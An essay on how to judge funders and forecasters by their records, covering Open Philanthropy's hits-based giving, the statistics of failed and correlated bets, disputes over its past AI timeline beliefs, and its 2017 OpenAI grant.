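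Garfinkel later explained that he had picked the examples that came to mind first. He had read old papers and mailing lists, and came away thinking that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He had meant to present the examples as the main beliefs behind each stage, but dropped that claim when he realised he couldn't defend it. He also conceded that his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky was under-supported, and said he could have offered the post simply as some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's estimates. The post is reasonable evidence that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly wrong about when a technology would arrive, but we can't infer from it how often he was wrong, or whether he was wrong more often than other people who made comparable claims.

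The claim that Garfinkel dropped would have made a better test. Few people have more than a handful of beliefs important enough to found or redirect an organisation over, so a critic who had to include them all would have little room to pick and choose. Someone would need to write down the rule for which statements count before checking how the predictions turned out. A person who didn't know the results could then extract every qualifying statement, with its date and any stated confidence. The same rule would have to apply to Hanson, Ngo and Garfinkel himself, or the judge wouldn't know what failure rate is normal in such a difficult subject.

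A funder's equivalent of a surgeon's logbook is a list of every grant above a certain size in a given period, including those nobody remembers. The large applications the funder turned down belong on the list too, since a grantmaker who rejects everything risky will have few failures. The list would still contain far fewer cases than the surgeon's, but neither the funder nor its critics would have chosen them because of how they turned out.

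## When most bets are expected to fail

In 2016, Open Philanthropy described an approach it called "hits-based giving", under which an excellent funder could see nine in ten of its large grants achieve nothing. It was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value (the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability) was high enough. In its example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

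Open Philanthropy suspected that much of the best philanthropy works like the riskier grant and has heavy-tailed payoffs, meaning that a few enormous successes make up most of the total. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, which may have saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A funder with one such success and many failures would still have done very well.

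These examples could mislead, because people remember the gambles that succeeded. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this, but replied that only a small number of prominent philanthropists were working on these issues. That answers only part of the worry, since each of those philanthropists may have made many other gambles that failed.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a good grantmaker's bets succeed 10% of the time and a weaker one's succeed 5% of the time. Over many grants, the good one will achieve twice as much if their successes are equally large. The chance that ten independent bets all fail is

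0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% for the good grantmaker, and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% for the weaker one

Ten failures in a row are therefore only 1.7 times as likely if she is the weaker one as if she is good. A judge who was 70% confident that she was good before the failures should still be 58% confident after them.

One success favours the good grantmaker by 2 to 1, which outweighs ten failures. If the eleventh bet succeeds after ten failures, the judge's confidence rises to 73%, slightly above where it started. It takes about 13 failures to cancel one success.

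At these rates, it would take 56 failures in a row to produce 20-to-1 evidence that she is the weaker grantmaker. Even a weaker grantmaker usually has some successes, so she would need about 180 bets on average to produce evidence that strong, compared with about 40 when the failure rates were 40% and 60%. Few people make 180 large grants in a career.

### Why the average payoff is unreliable

Counting successes ignores their size, which matters a lot when payoffs are heavy-tailed. Two grantmakers might both succeed 10% of the time, while one's successes do a hundred times as much good as the other's. Someone judging them might therefore prefer to compare their average payoff per grant.

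When most bets are expected to fail, a small sample may contain none of the rare successes that determine the average. Suppose one grant in a hundred produces 1,000 units of good and the rest produce nothing, so the true average is 10. After 20 grants, there is an 82% chance that the observed average is zero. If one grant has succeeded, the observed average is 50, five times the true figure, and no set of 20 results gives an average close to 10.

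In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) estimates how many observations from a heavy-tailed distribution would give an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve, which describes things like people's heights. For a Pareto distribution (a standard model of heavy tails) with a tail exponent of 3, he gets 543. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. For an exponent of about 1.14, which corresponds to the "80/20" rule that a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, he gets more than a billion.

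Both figures seem too high. Taleb's shortcut formula doesn't follow from his definition, which gives roughly 60 observations in the first case and more than a million in the second. But the correction does little to help someone judge a grantmaker, because nobody knows which exponent fits AI safety grants, and no foundation will make a million of them. A foundation that dismissed the grantmakers with the lowest average payoffs would mostly dismiss those who hadn't had a big success yet.

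### When a success is a bad sign

The 2-to-1 ratio for a success depends on weaker grantmakers succeeding less often. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who rely on intuition and overreact to signals predict them more often. They therefore get more of them right, but also raise many more false alarms.

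Suppose that ten of 1,000 young companies will become giants. Pitches from eight of those ten dazzle investors, but so do pitches from 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 companies with dazzling pitches, or about 7.5%, will become giants. A careful investor knows this and never predicts that a particular company will become a giant, so she is wrong ten times. An investor who overreacts predicts a giant whenever a pitch dazzles him. He misses two giants and wrongly predicts that 99 other companies will become giants, so he is wrong 101 times, but unlike her, he can name eight giants that he spotted early.

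Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economic forecasters. They used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction (Keohane, 2011, *That guy who called the big one?*). The forecaster who correctly called the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. That forecaster's predictions missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*).

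Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey for 2005 after predicting high inflation. A visit to a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans had convinced him that people had money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments, and the results also fitted the model. Denrell says the people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors.

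Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, reports that the correlation in Denrell and Fang's study between correctly predicting extreme outcomes and average forecast error was 0.53. It objects that three years of data are too few, and that the correlation is partly automatic because people who often stray far from the average forecast tend to have large errors. The first objection is fair, since a more turbulent period might have rewarded bold forecasters. The second is much of the mechanism Denrell and Fang propose, so it doesn't refute them, but it shows that their result depends on the average forecast being reasonably good. When most forecasters are badly wrong in the same direction, someone far from the average may be right, as may have happened with the people who expected fast AI progress.

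Popularity can also make success misleading. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40 to 45, a worse prospect than for acts that had peaked between 22 and 30. Liu and Tsay attribute this to word of mouth, which turns a little early luck into enormous success, so the biggest hits depend more on luck than moderate ones do. Something similar could happen when a well-known funder backs a new AI safety organisation. Other donors and talented applicants may follow the funder's lead, and the organisation's growth then looks like proof that the funder recognised unusual promise.

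A hits-based funder can still back long shots. Denrell and Fang measured the accuracy of forecasts, and a bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose that backing any of the 107 dazzling companies costs $1 million, and that each of the eight future giants returns $100 million. Backing all 107 costs $107 million and returns $800 million. The careful investor should do this while still thinking that each company will probably disappoint her. The overreacting investor would make the same bets and have the same eight successes, but he would have expected 107. Since their results are identical, a judge would have to compare the probabilities they wrote down beforehand to tell which of them has better judgment.

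### Failures that do harm

The failed bets so far have lost only the money and time put into them. A bet can also leave the world worse off than if the funder had done nothing, for example by speeding up a dangerous technology or turning policymakers against a good idea. Harmful failures like these need a separate calculation. If good decision-makers cause a large harm in 1% of their bets and careless ones do so in 5%, one such harm is 5-to-1 evidence of carelessness, as strong as the invented accounts were against the grantmaker who missed them. If good decision-makers succeed in 10% of their bets and careless ones in 5%, it would take 30 harmless failures in a row to provide evidence as strong.

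It takes about 39 harmless bets to offset the evidence from one harmful bet, because a good decision-maker is only slightly more likely than a bad one to make a harmless bet, by 99 to 95.

The argument for hits-based giving defends grants that fail by accomplishing nothing. The risky grant in Open Philanthropy's example has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and no chance of killing anyone. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky similarly imagined a philanthropist making ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and one goes very well, and compared this to venture capital. But a venture capitalist who backs a worthless company can lose only what she invested. The harm from a grant that helps to create something dangerous has no such limit, and most of it falls on other people.

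Suppose the risky grant also had a 4% chance of causing 5,000 deaths. Its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 300, and the safe grant would be clearly better. A funder who overlooked the 4% would still think the two equally good. If she made ten such grants, there would be a 66% chance that none did any harm, so she might not learn of the mistake from her results for years.

Open Philanthropy did address this danger. It told its staff to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to be more cautious and look harder for counterarguments when the potential damage was greater. It also noted that it had chosen its historical examples for the size of their impact, whether or not that impact was good. One was the funding of the conservative legal movement in the United States, which some people regard as a triumph and others as a disaster. A grant that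 could improve a whole profession or industry can often harm it too, so the bets with the largest possible successes may also need to be examined most carefully for what could go wrong.

A defender could make the same excuse for harms. Some useful work on AI involves dealing with companies or governments that might misuse the help, and a funder who refused every such risk would achieve little. She may have estimated a 10% chance of harm and reasonably judged that the benefits were worth it. If so, she expected some harms, just as she expected some empty failures. And if good decision-makers cause harm in 4% of bets of this kind and careless ones in 5%, one harm raises the odds that she is careless by a factor of only 1.25.

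This defence can succeed, but it needs evidence from the particular case. Saying that most grants fail doesn't show that anyone considered this harm, or that the possible benefit was large enough to justify it. If the funder named the danger in the grant memo and explained why they accepted it, a judge can assess that reasoning. If outsiders warned of the danger and the funder left it out of the memo, the harm is much stronger evidence of carelessness. The judge also has to establish that the bet caused harm, which people still dispute for the OpenAI grant.

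### Whether anything can count against such a funder

Hits-based giving can seem to protect a funder from all criticism. Open Philanthropy warned that outsiders would often think it was making poor decisions based on speculation, thin evidence and "self-reinforcing intellectual bubbles". It didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and it wouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts or put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Karnofsky shared a house with friends from effective altruism, and thought barring friends from advising him or seeking grants would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most.

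A grant that had little evidence behind it and went to a friend can still be evidence of carelessness, even if a brilliant funder would make some grants like it. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often careless funders make such grants. Suppose 30% of a good funder's grants fit that description and 60% of a careless one's do. Each such grant is then 2-to-1 evidence of carelessness. Open Philanthropy itself accepted that there was a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed, and that ties to grantees greatly raised the risk of losing objectivity.

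*Effective altruism is self-recommending*, an essay published soon after the OpenAI grant, makes a more serious criticism. It compares GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, to a three-year-old who was supposed to earn stickers on a chart for good behaviour but covered the whole chart with stickers herself. GiveWell measured its impact by visits to its website and by the money that donors gave on its recommendation, so it was measuring how much people trusted it. It hadn't checked whether its predictions about lives saved had come true.

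One of GiveWell's top recommendations from 2009 to 2011 was VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccine delivery in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, which led donors to give it more than $2 million. GiveWell later found problems with the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt that its pilot programme had worked as well as it first seemed, but still counted the $2 million in its own impact figures. The essay does credit GiveWell with being unusually careful for a major funder and with checking that charities did the work they described.

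Open Philanthropy took on more speculative projects, where results are even harder to measure. Suppose a funder moves her money from a project she thinks will save 100 lives to one she thinks will save 1,000. Her estimate of her impact rises tenfold, but that is no evidence about her judgment, because the estimate would rise whether she had become better at finding opportunities or more credulous. Her estimates for the projects she funds are also likely to be too high on average, because she picks the projects with the highest estimates, and those are disproportionately the ones she has overrated.

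The essay recommends auditing actual results before giving more money, and admits that this would slow good programmes. It would stop almost all research whose benefits take twenty years to appear, though some checks are possible much sooner.

One way to judge a funder that expects most of its bets to fail is to count its hits. Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study that would do this, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* There are many more grants to count now, and Coefficient Giving alone says it has made over 6,000 since 2014, worth more than $8 billion. Suppose a funder claims that 10% of its grants will be hits, and an assessor looks at 100 independent grants that are old enough to judge. If the claim is true, the chance of finding two hits or fewer is only about 0.2%. If the true rate is 2%, the chance is about 68%. Finding two hits or fewer would therefore be very strong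 evidence against the claim, although ten failures by one grantmaker would show very little.

Someone, preferably not the funder, would have to define a hit before looking at the results. Otherwise the funder could claim success whenever an organisation it funded grew. The assessor should also count hits in each field separately. Coefficient Giving funds global health as well as AI safety, and saving lives with proven health programmes doesn't show that its staff can pick good AI research.

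A judge can also look at how the funder handled uncertainty. Open Philanthropy said its approach differed from arrogance partly because it admitted its doubts, worked hard to understand the case against its ideas, and avoided deception. Outsiders can partly observe whether a funder does these things. Open Philanthropy also said that its public write-ups should give the main arguments on both sides and the premises its view depended on. A funder that described every speculative grant as an obvious choice would fail this standard, regardless of how many of its grants succeeded.

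A funder's choice of risks can be criticized even before anything goes wrong. For the grants that could do the most damage, a reviewer could check whether the memos described a plausible worst case, whether anyone looked for people who disagreed, and whether the funder was more cautious than with harmless grants. If the memos describe the best case in detail and never mention the worst, the funder is probably taking risks it hasn't noticed.

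## When many choices rest on one belief

An assessor who counts the successes among 100 grants learns a lot about the funder's judgment if the grants are independent, but one funder's grants rarely are. Many of them may rest on the same belief, for example that advanced AI is thirty years away, and fail together if that belief is false.

### What a correlated record is worth

The correlation r between two outcomes is 0 if knowing one is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose a funder makes n grants, each outcome has the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely it can vary), and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation. The variance of the total is then nσ² for the separate grants, plus rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of matching one grant with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average result:

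(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent grants has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty grants with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.98. The figure never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here, however many grants the funder makes.

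Even a weaker correlation of 0.1 greatly reduces the evidence that grants provide. Twenty grants then provide about as much evidence as 7 independent ones, and no number of grants can provide more than 10 independent ones would. In the earlier example, a judge needed about 40 independent bets to tell an incompetent decision-maker from a competent one, so she could never get enough evidence from these grants.

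The outcomes of grants with different staff and topics can have a correlation of about 0.5 if the grants rely on the same belief. Suppose the belief has an even chance of being true, and each grant succeeds 85% of the time if the belief is true and 15% of the time if it is false. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, any two of them have a correlation of 0.49.

A judge can't tell from the results how correlated the grants were, because a shared false belief and bad judgment can produce the same run of failures. She has to check which grants would still have made sense if the belief were false.

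### One mistake and twenty failures

Suppose the belief turns out to be false, and 17 of the funder's 20 grants fail. A judge treats the 20 outcomes as independent and uses the earlier failure rates of 40% for competent people and 60% for incompetent ones. Because there are 14 more failures than successes, her likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁴, or almost 300 to 1, in favor of incompetence. Her confidence that the funder is competent drops from 70% to below 1%.

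But the funder may have made only one mistake, holding the belief. Suppose 40% of competent people and 60% of incompetent people would have held it on the same evidence, and competence made no difference to the grants after that. The twenty results together then favour incompetence by 1.5 to 1, the same as one failed bet, and the judge should still be 61% confident that the funder is competent.

The same results are far stronger evidence about the belief. Each failure is 5.7 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true, so three failures in a row are about 180 times as likely. Seventeen failures and three successes make it almost certain that the belief is false, unless something else, such as a recession, hurt all the grants at once.

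How much that matters depends on whether the belief still guides anyone's decisions. If next year's budget relies on it, the funder should review the whole budget, but if the funder has already dropped the belief, the judge has mostly learned about past decisions.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

A dispute from December 2025 concerns whether one organisation's grants depended on a shared belief in this way. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that Open Philanthropy had overestimated how long advanced AI would take to arrive and underestimated the risk of catastrophe. He thought these beliefs had controlled its funding and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones. Yudkowsky, whose own forecasts have a mixed record, asked insiders to prove him wrong.

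His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that estimated when AI would change the world as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander (2026) explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra compared the amount of computation AI developers could afford, which was growing steadily, with the amount they would need to train such a system. Nobody knew the second amount, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. One guess was based on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another on all the computation animal brains have performed since they first evolved. Assuming 2020 methods, the guesses ranged from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10⁴¹, while GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had needed about 10²³. Cotra's median date was about 2050.

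His other example was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, put the risk at about 5%. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimated a probability for each and multiplied them. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy, because a long enough chain of moderate-looking probabilities always gives a small number. For instance, six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%. Carlsmith published the report in 2021 and raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022.

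Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that the two reports represented its view, and that this view would decide whether his institute got money, so he had a stake in the dispute. The only evidence he would accept against his charge is that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them. He didn't think it was enough that the organisation tolerated dissent or had publicly conceded a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. He compared that concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship interrupting the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

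If he is right that two numbers determined the funding, then Open Philanthropy's AI grants were close to being one large bet. He would have found a very expensive error, but he couldn't also count each disappointing grant as separate evidence of incompetence.

### What the insiders replied

Rohin Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He agreed that a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10% were fair summaries of the organisation's view around 2020, but he thought the numbers made little difference to its grants for technical research. He argued that almost everyone prefers to work on the scenarios in which AI arrives soon and is dangerous, because those are easier to influence.

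Buck Shlegeris went further, saying he believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the two reports suggested. He cited a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was important to how highly the organisation ranked AI. Shlegeris thought a funder who assumed that AI was over 30 years away would have made very different grants.

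Karnofsky, who oversaw this work from 2016 to 2022, said that in late 2021 he put the chance at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now puts it above 50% by about 2031. He had often asked what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left, and wanted it to make the best grants for those cases. He also objected to judging decisions by predictions. A trader needs to know whether to buy or sell, and how to hedge, but doesn't need a full forecast of the share price. Karnofsky thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted less work on policy and more money given out.

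These replies are good evidence that the 2050 median did not dictate the technical grants. But if a grant hardly depended on timelines, Open Philanthropy's defenders can't excuse its failure by pointing to a false belief about timelines. A judge should also treat such grants as more independent of one another than Yudkowsky's account implies.

Timelines probably mattered more for grants to persuade the public or politicians that AI was coming soon. Shah said he knew nothing about how Open Philanthropy had treated such grants, though he recalled few proposals in 2020 that were ready to fund. Yudkowsky's charge has been answered least for this kind of grant.

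Others offered evidence of dissent. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model in early 2023 that added AI speeding up its own development. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Someone who had worked on the model said that the argument already existed in a spreadsheet in December 2021, and that a nearly final version was ready well before ChatGPT. This answers the suspicion, raised by its publication two months after ChatGPT, that the organisation had held the model back until short timelines were respectable. But the existence of the argument in a spreadsheet doesn't show that it influenced spending, and the new median was still twenty years off.

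In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog writes as the head of an Open Philanthropy team that funded AI governance. He says his own reasoning since 2010 has been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure after allowing for other people's opinions. He also says there is no single institutional view. By Yudkowsky's test, this is better evidence than the spreadsheet because lukeprog had some say over grants.

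The part of the charge about Oxford held up worst against the evidence. In 2017, Toby Ord ran an exercise with colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and he posted the results in reply to Yudkowsky. The participants' eight median dates for human-level AI were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. They didn't see each other's answers during the exercise. Only two of the eight dates were anywhere near as late as Cotra's median, which she published in 2020.

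Researchers and grantmakers still disagree about how much grantees shifted their views towards the funder's. Yudkowsky thinks grantees knew what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear, and he remembers staff telling him which beliefs to address. Shah remembers being frustrated when he asked a staff member for an opinion and they refused because they didn't want grantees to copy them. Both are recalling private conversations, and different staff members may well have behaved differently.

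### Was the belief false, and was it careless?

Some people deny that Open Philanthropy got the date wrong. Matthew Barnett thinks Cotra's 2050 was reasonable, because she had defined her target as AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and he expects that around 2045. Her forecast is still open, but AI has advanced so quickly that a date in the 2050s now looks very unlikely, and Karnofsky has moved his median almost thirty years earlier. If the transformation comes by 2036, that will be 5-to-1 evidence in favour of someone who gave it a 50% chance over someone who gave it 10%.

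Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate has had no comparable test, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI he was writing about. Shah still thinks 10% was fine. If Open Philanthropy was wrong about timelines, that is very little evidence about whether it was wrong about the risk, unless the same flaw in its reasoning produced both numbers.

Yudkowsky thinks it did. He believes the staff were earnest but didn't realise how hard it is to form beliefs without being influenced by what funders and friends want to hear. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the Oxford researchers, described the reports as honest attempts to make reasoning public, Yudkowsky answered that "there are higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error".

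Critics of Cotra's report say its faults were visible when it came out. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* criticises the guess from evolution, more than 90% of which comes from nematode worms. How much computation worms perform has no obvious bearing on how to build an AI, and the essay argues that a method that can produce such a number shouldn't be trusted for its other numbers either. Alexander's defence shows that dropping the highest and lowest guesses hardly changes the forecast date, because they cancel out, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection to the method.

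One commenter on the essay described a more cautious approach he took in 2015, when he had to forecast the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years ahead. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, compared with a factor of ten trillion for Cotra's guesses. He told his bosses that no single figure would help anyone, and gave them a chart of possible developments and how to respond to each.

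Shah thinks Cotra's method for predicting timelines is flawed but better than the alternatives. He argues that funders can't avoid making a decision, because doing nothing is also a decision. Alexander credits the method with predicting that more computation would drive progress, which many people doubted in 2020. He thinks its date was about twenty years too late because some of the model's inputs were wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, says he changed the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030.

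Yudkowsky dismissed the model because it could give 2030 or 2050 depending on its inputs, so people would choose the inputs that suited their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Whoever is right, the failure of the 2050 date counts against the inputs more than the model's structure, so a funder who threw out the whole model after the surprise would lose the part that worked.

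It is therefore harder to judge whether holding the belief was careless than whether it was false. Yudkowsky had published a long critique before ChatGPT, so the warning was available. But he mainly argued that nobody knew the date and that Cotra's was too late, which is less useful to a grantmaker than a better estimate. Karnofsky says he knew of very few people whose comparably specific predictions proved more accurate, though he credits Kokotajlo with one.

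### Comparison with people who faced the same surprise

Karnofsky's defence compares Open Philanthropy with its peers. Suppose 90% of good forecasters and 95% of poor ones underestimated AI progress. The error would then be almost no evidence that someone is a poor forecaster, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If only 20% of good forecasters and 60% of poor ones had underestimated it, the ratio would be 3, and the error would be stronger evidence.

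The same comparison works for grants. If two funders who both believed that AI was far off made twenty grants each, and six of the first funder's grants succeeded but only one of the second's did, the difference comes from some mixture of skill and luck, not from the belief they shared.

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) has the best recent figures. It compares forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

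| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027 scenario | The largest AI company earns $38 billion, annualised, in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
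| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. His FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most of his panel's, but still far too low. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. A funder who planned in early 2025 for slower AI progress than occurred made the same mistake as nearly everyone whose job was to forecast it, so a judge should hardly count it against her.

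The company leaders came closest, but they aren't quite her peers, because they could see their companies' unreleased models and had a commercial reason to sound optimistic whatever they saw. One bold prediction that comes true also doesn't show that someone is usually accurate, as with the economic forecasters who correctly predicted extreme events.

We can't use Todd's figures to excuse beliefs from 2020, when the evidence was different. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared forecasts made closer to that time. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, predicted in her report that companies would spend $1 billion on training a single model in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected far lower spending, with the most expensive training run costing $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030.

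Shah thinks Open Philanthropy looks good by a similar comparison. Between 2016 and 2020, most people acted as if human-level AI were very far off, while Open Philanthropy put serious money into the possibility that it wasn't. It was early compared with other large foundations, though Cotra's median was late compared with the eight people in Ord's exercise. MacAskill recalls that close advisers to Open Philanthropy also had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. Other foundations are the fairer comparison for the decision to fund AI safety at all, but the date is better judged against the Oxford researchers and the advisers, because they had read much the same arguments. The error was much less common among them.

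### When the peers copied each other

"Nearly everyone got it wrong" is a weaker excuse if nearly everyone was following the same few people. The formula for effective sample size applies to forecasters as well as grants. If the errors of 1,000 people have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their agreement is only about as informative as that of two independent people, so it shows little about how hard the question was.

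Shah accepts that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, and he attributes this more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money. He says the same about Yudkowsky's admirers, and thinks both groups underestimate how much they defer. A funder can't excuse its forecast by saying that others shared it if they got it from the funder.

Secrecy makes copying worse. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so publicly would draw others into building AI without convincing them of the danger. Outsiders who deferred to the public view therefore didn't know everything the insiders thought. The commenter wished people would publish hashes of such beliefs. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which reveals nothing at the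 time but lets the writer prove later what they wrote.

Deference to Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the superforecasters' error. Yudkowsky suspected that they had sensed what Open Philanthropy wanted. He pointed to its contest for criticisms of its views on AI, where by his account all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. But the superforecasters were much more sceptical of fast progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff, so copying the staff would have made them more accurate. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. The AI researchers who said 2054 probably didn't get their date from Open Philanthropy either, though they may have got it from each other.

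When many people make the same error, how quickly each of them corrects it can be a better way to compare their judgment than the error itself. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned AI forecasts with funding from Open Philanthropy, found that progress on a math test surprised basically everyone. The better forecasters adjusted after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on. Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 by 2022, and Todd says he fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025.

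A second or third surprise in the same direction is harder to excuse than the first. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this surprised many people, including METR's own team. He thinks it shouldn't have, because the companies had been saying much the same about themselves. Distrusting the companies' statements was reasonable, given their interest in impressing investors, but it was less reasonable for people who had already underestimated progress several times.

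The field's shared belief may now be that AI will arrive very soon, and choices that rely on it could fail together too. Another of Mowshowitz's essays, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), warns against plans that need more time than AI may leave and plans that would collapse if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A funder who takes both warnings seriously might make ten grants that succeed only if AI comes soon and ten that succeed only if it comes late. About half will fail either way. Someone who counted those failures without looking at what each grant was for would blame her for hedging.

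## The 2017 OpenAI grant as a test case

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, a research laboratory that had started as a nonprofit two years earlier. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join its board. The grant is a useful test because Open Philanthropy published its reasons at the time. The grant also depended on the belief, which many people in AI safety have since acted on, that they can make an AI company more careful by working with it from the inside.

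### What Open Philanthropy hoped to buy

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee that work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but it didn't base the grant on that. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the partnership.

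Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It also thought nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so it wanted to be in a position to react to whatever happened. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. Open Philanthropy was willing to invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

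The two organisations had disagreed at first. OpenAI's founders had emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might either reduce or increase the risks. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement and called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, though it said new disagreements wouldn't be a surprise.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably gave Open Philanthropy better information about OpenAI's research than most funders could get. They also made it harder for Karnofsky to judge the people there impartially.

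### What Karnofsky has said since

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky rejected the view that OpenAI had been bad for the world. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the company from the grant, which had given Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

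By July 2025, Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, which Daniela Amodei, now his wife, had co-founded. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he declined to share his opinions about what happened at OpenAI, but said he had become less positive about unusual governance structures. Years earlier, he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to support, and governance appealed to him because it is hard to reverse. He now thinks such structures can go wrong in unexpected ways and provoke a backlash, and that anyone who trusts an AI company because of one governance mechanism is likely to be disappointed.

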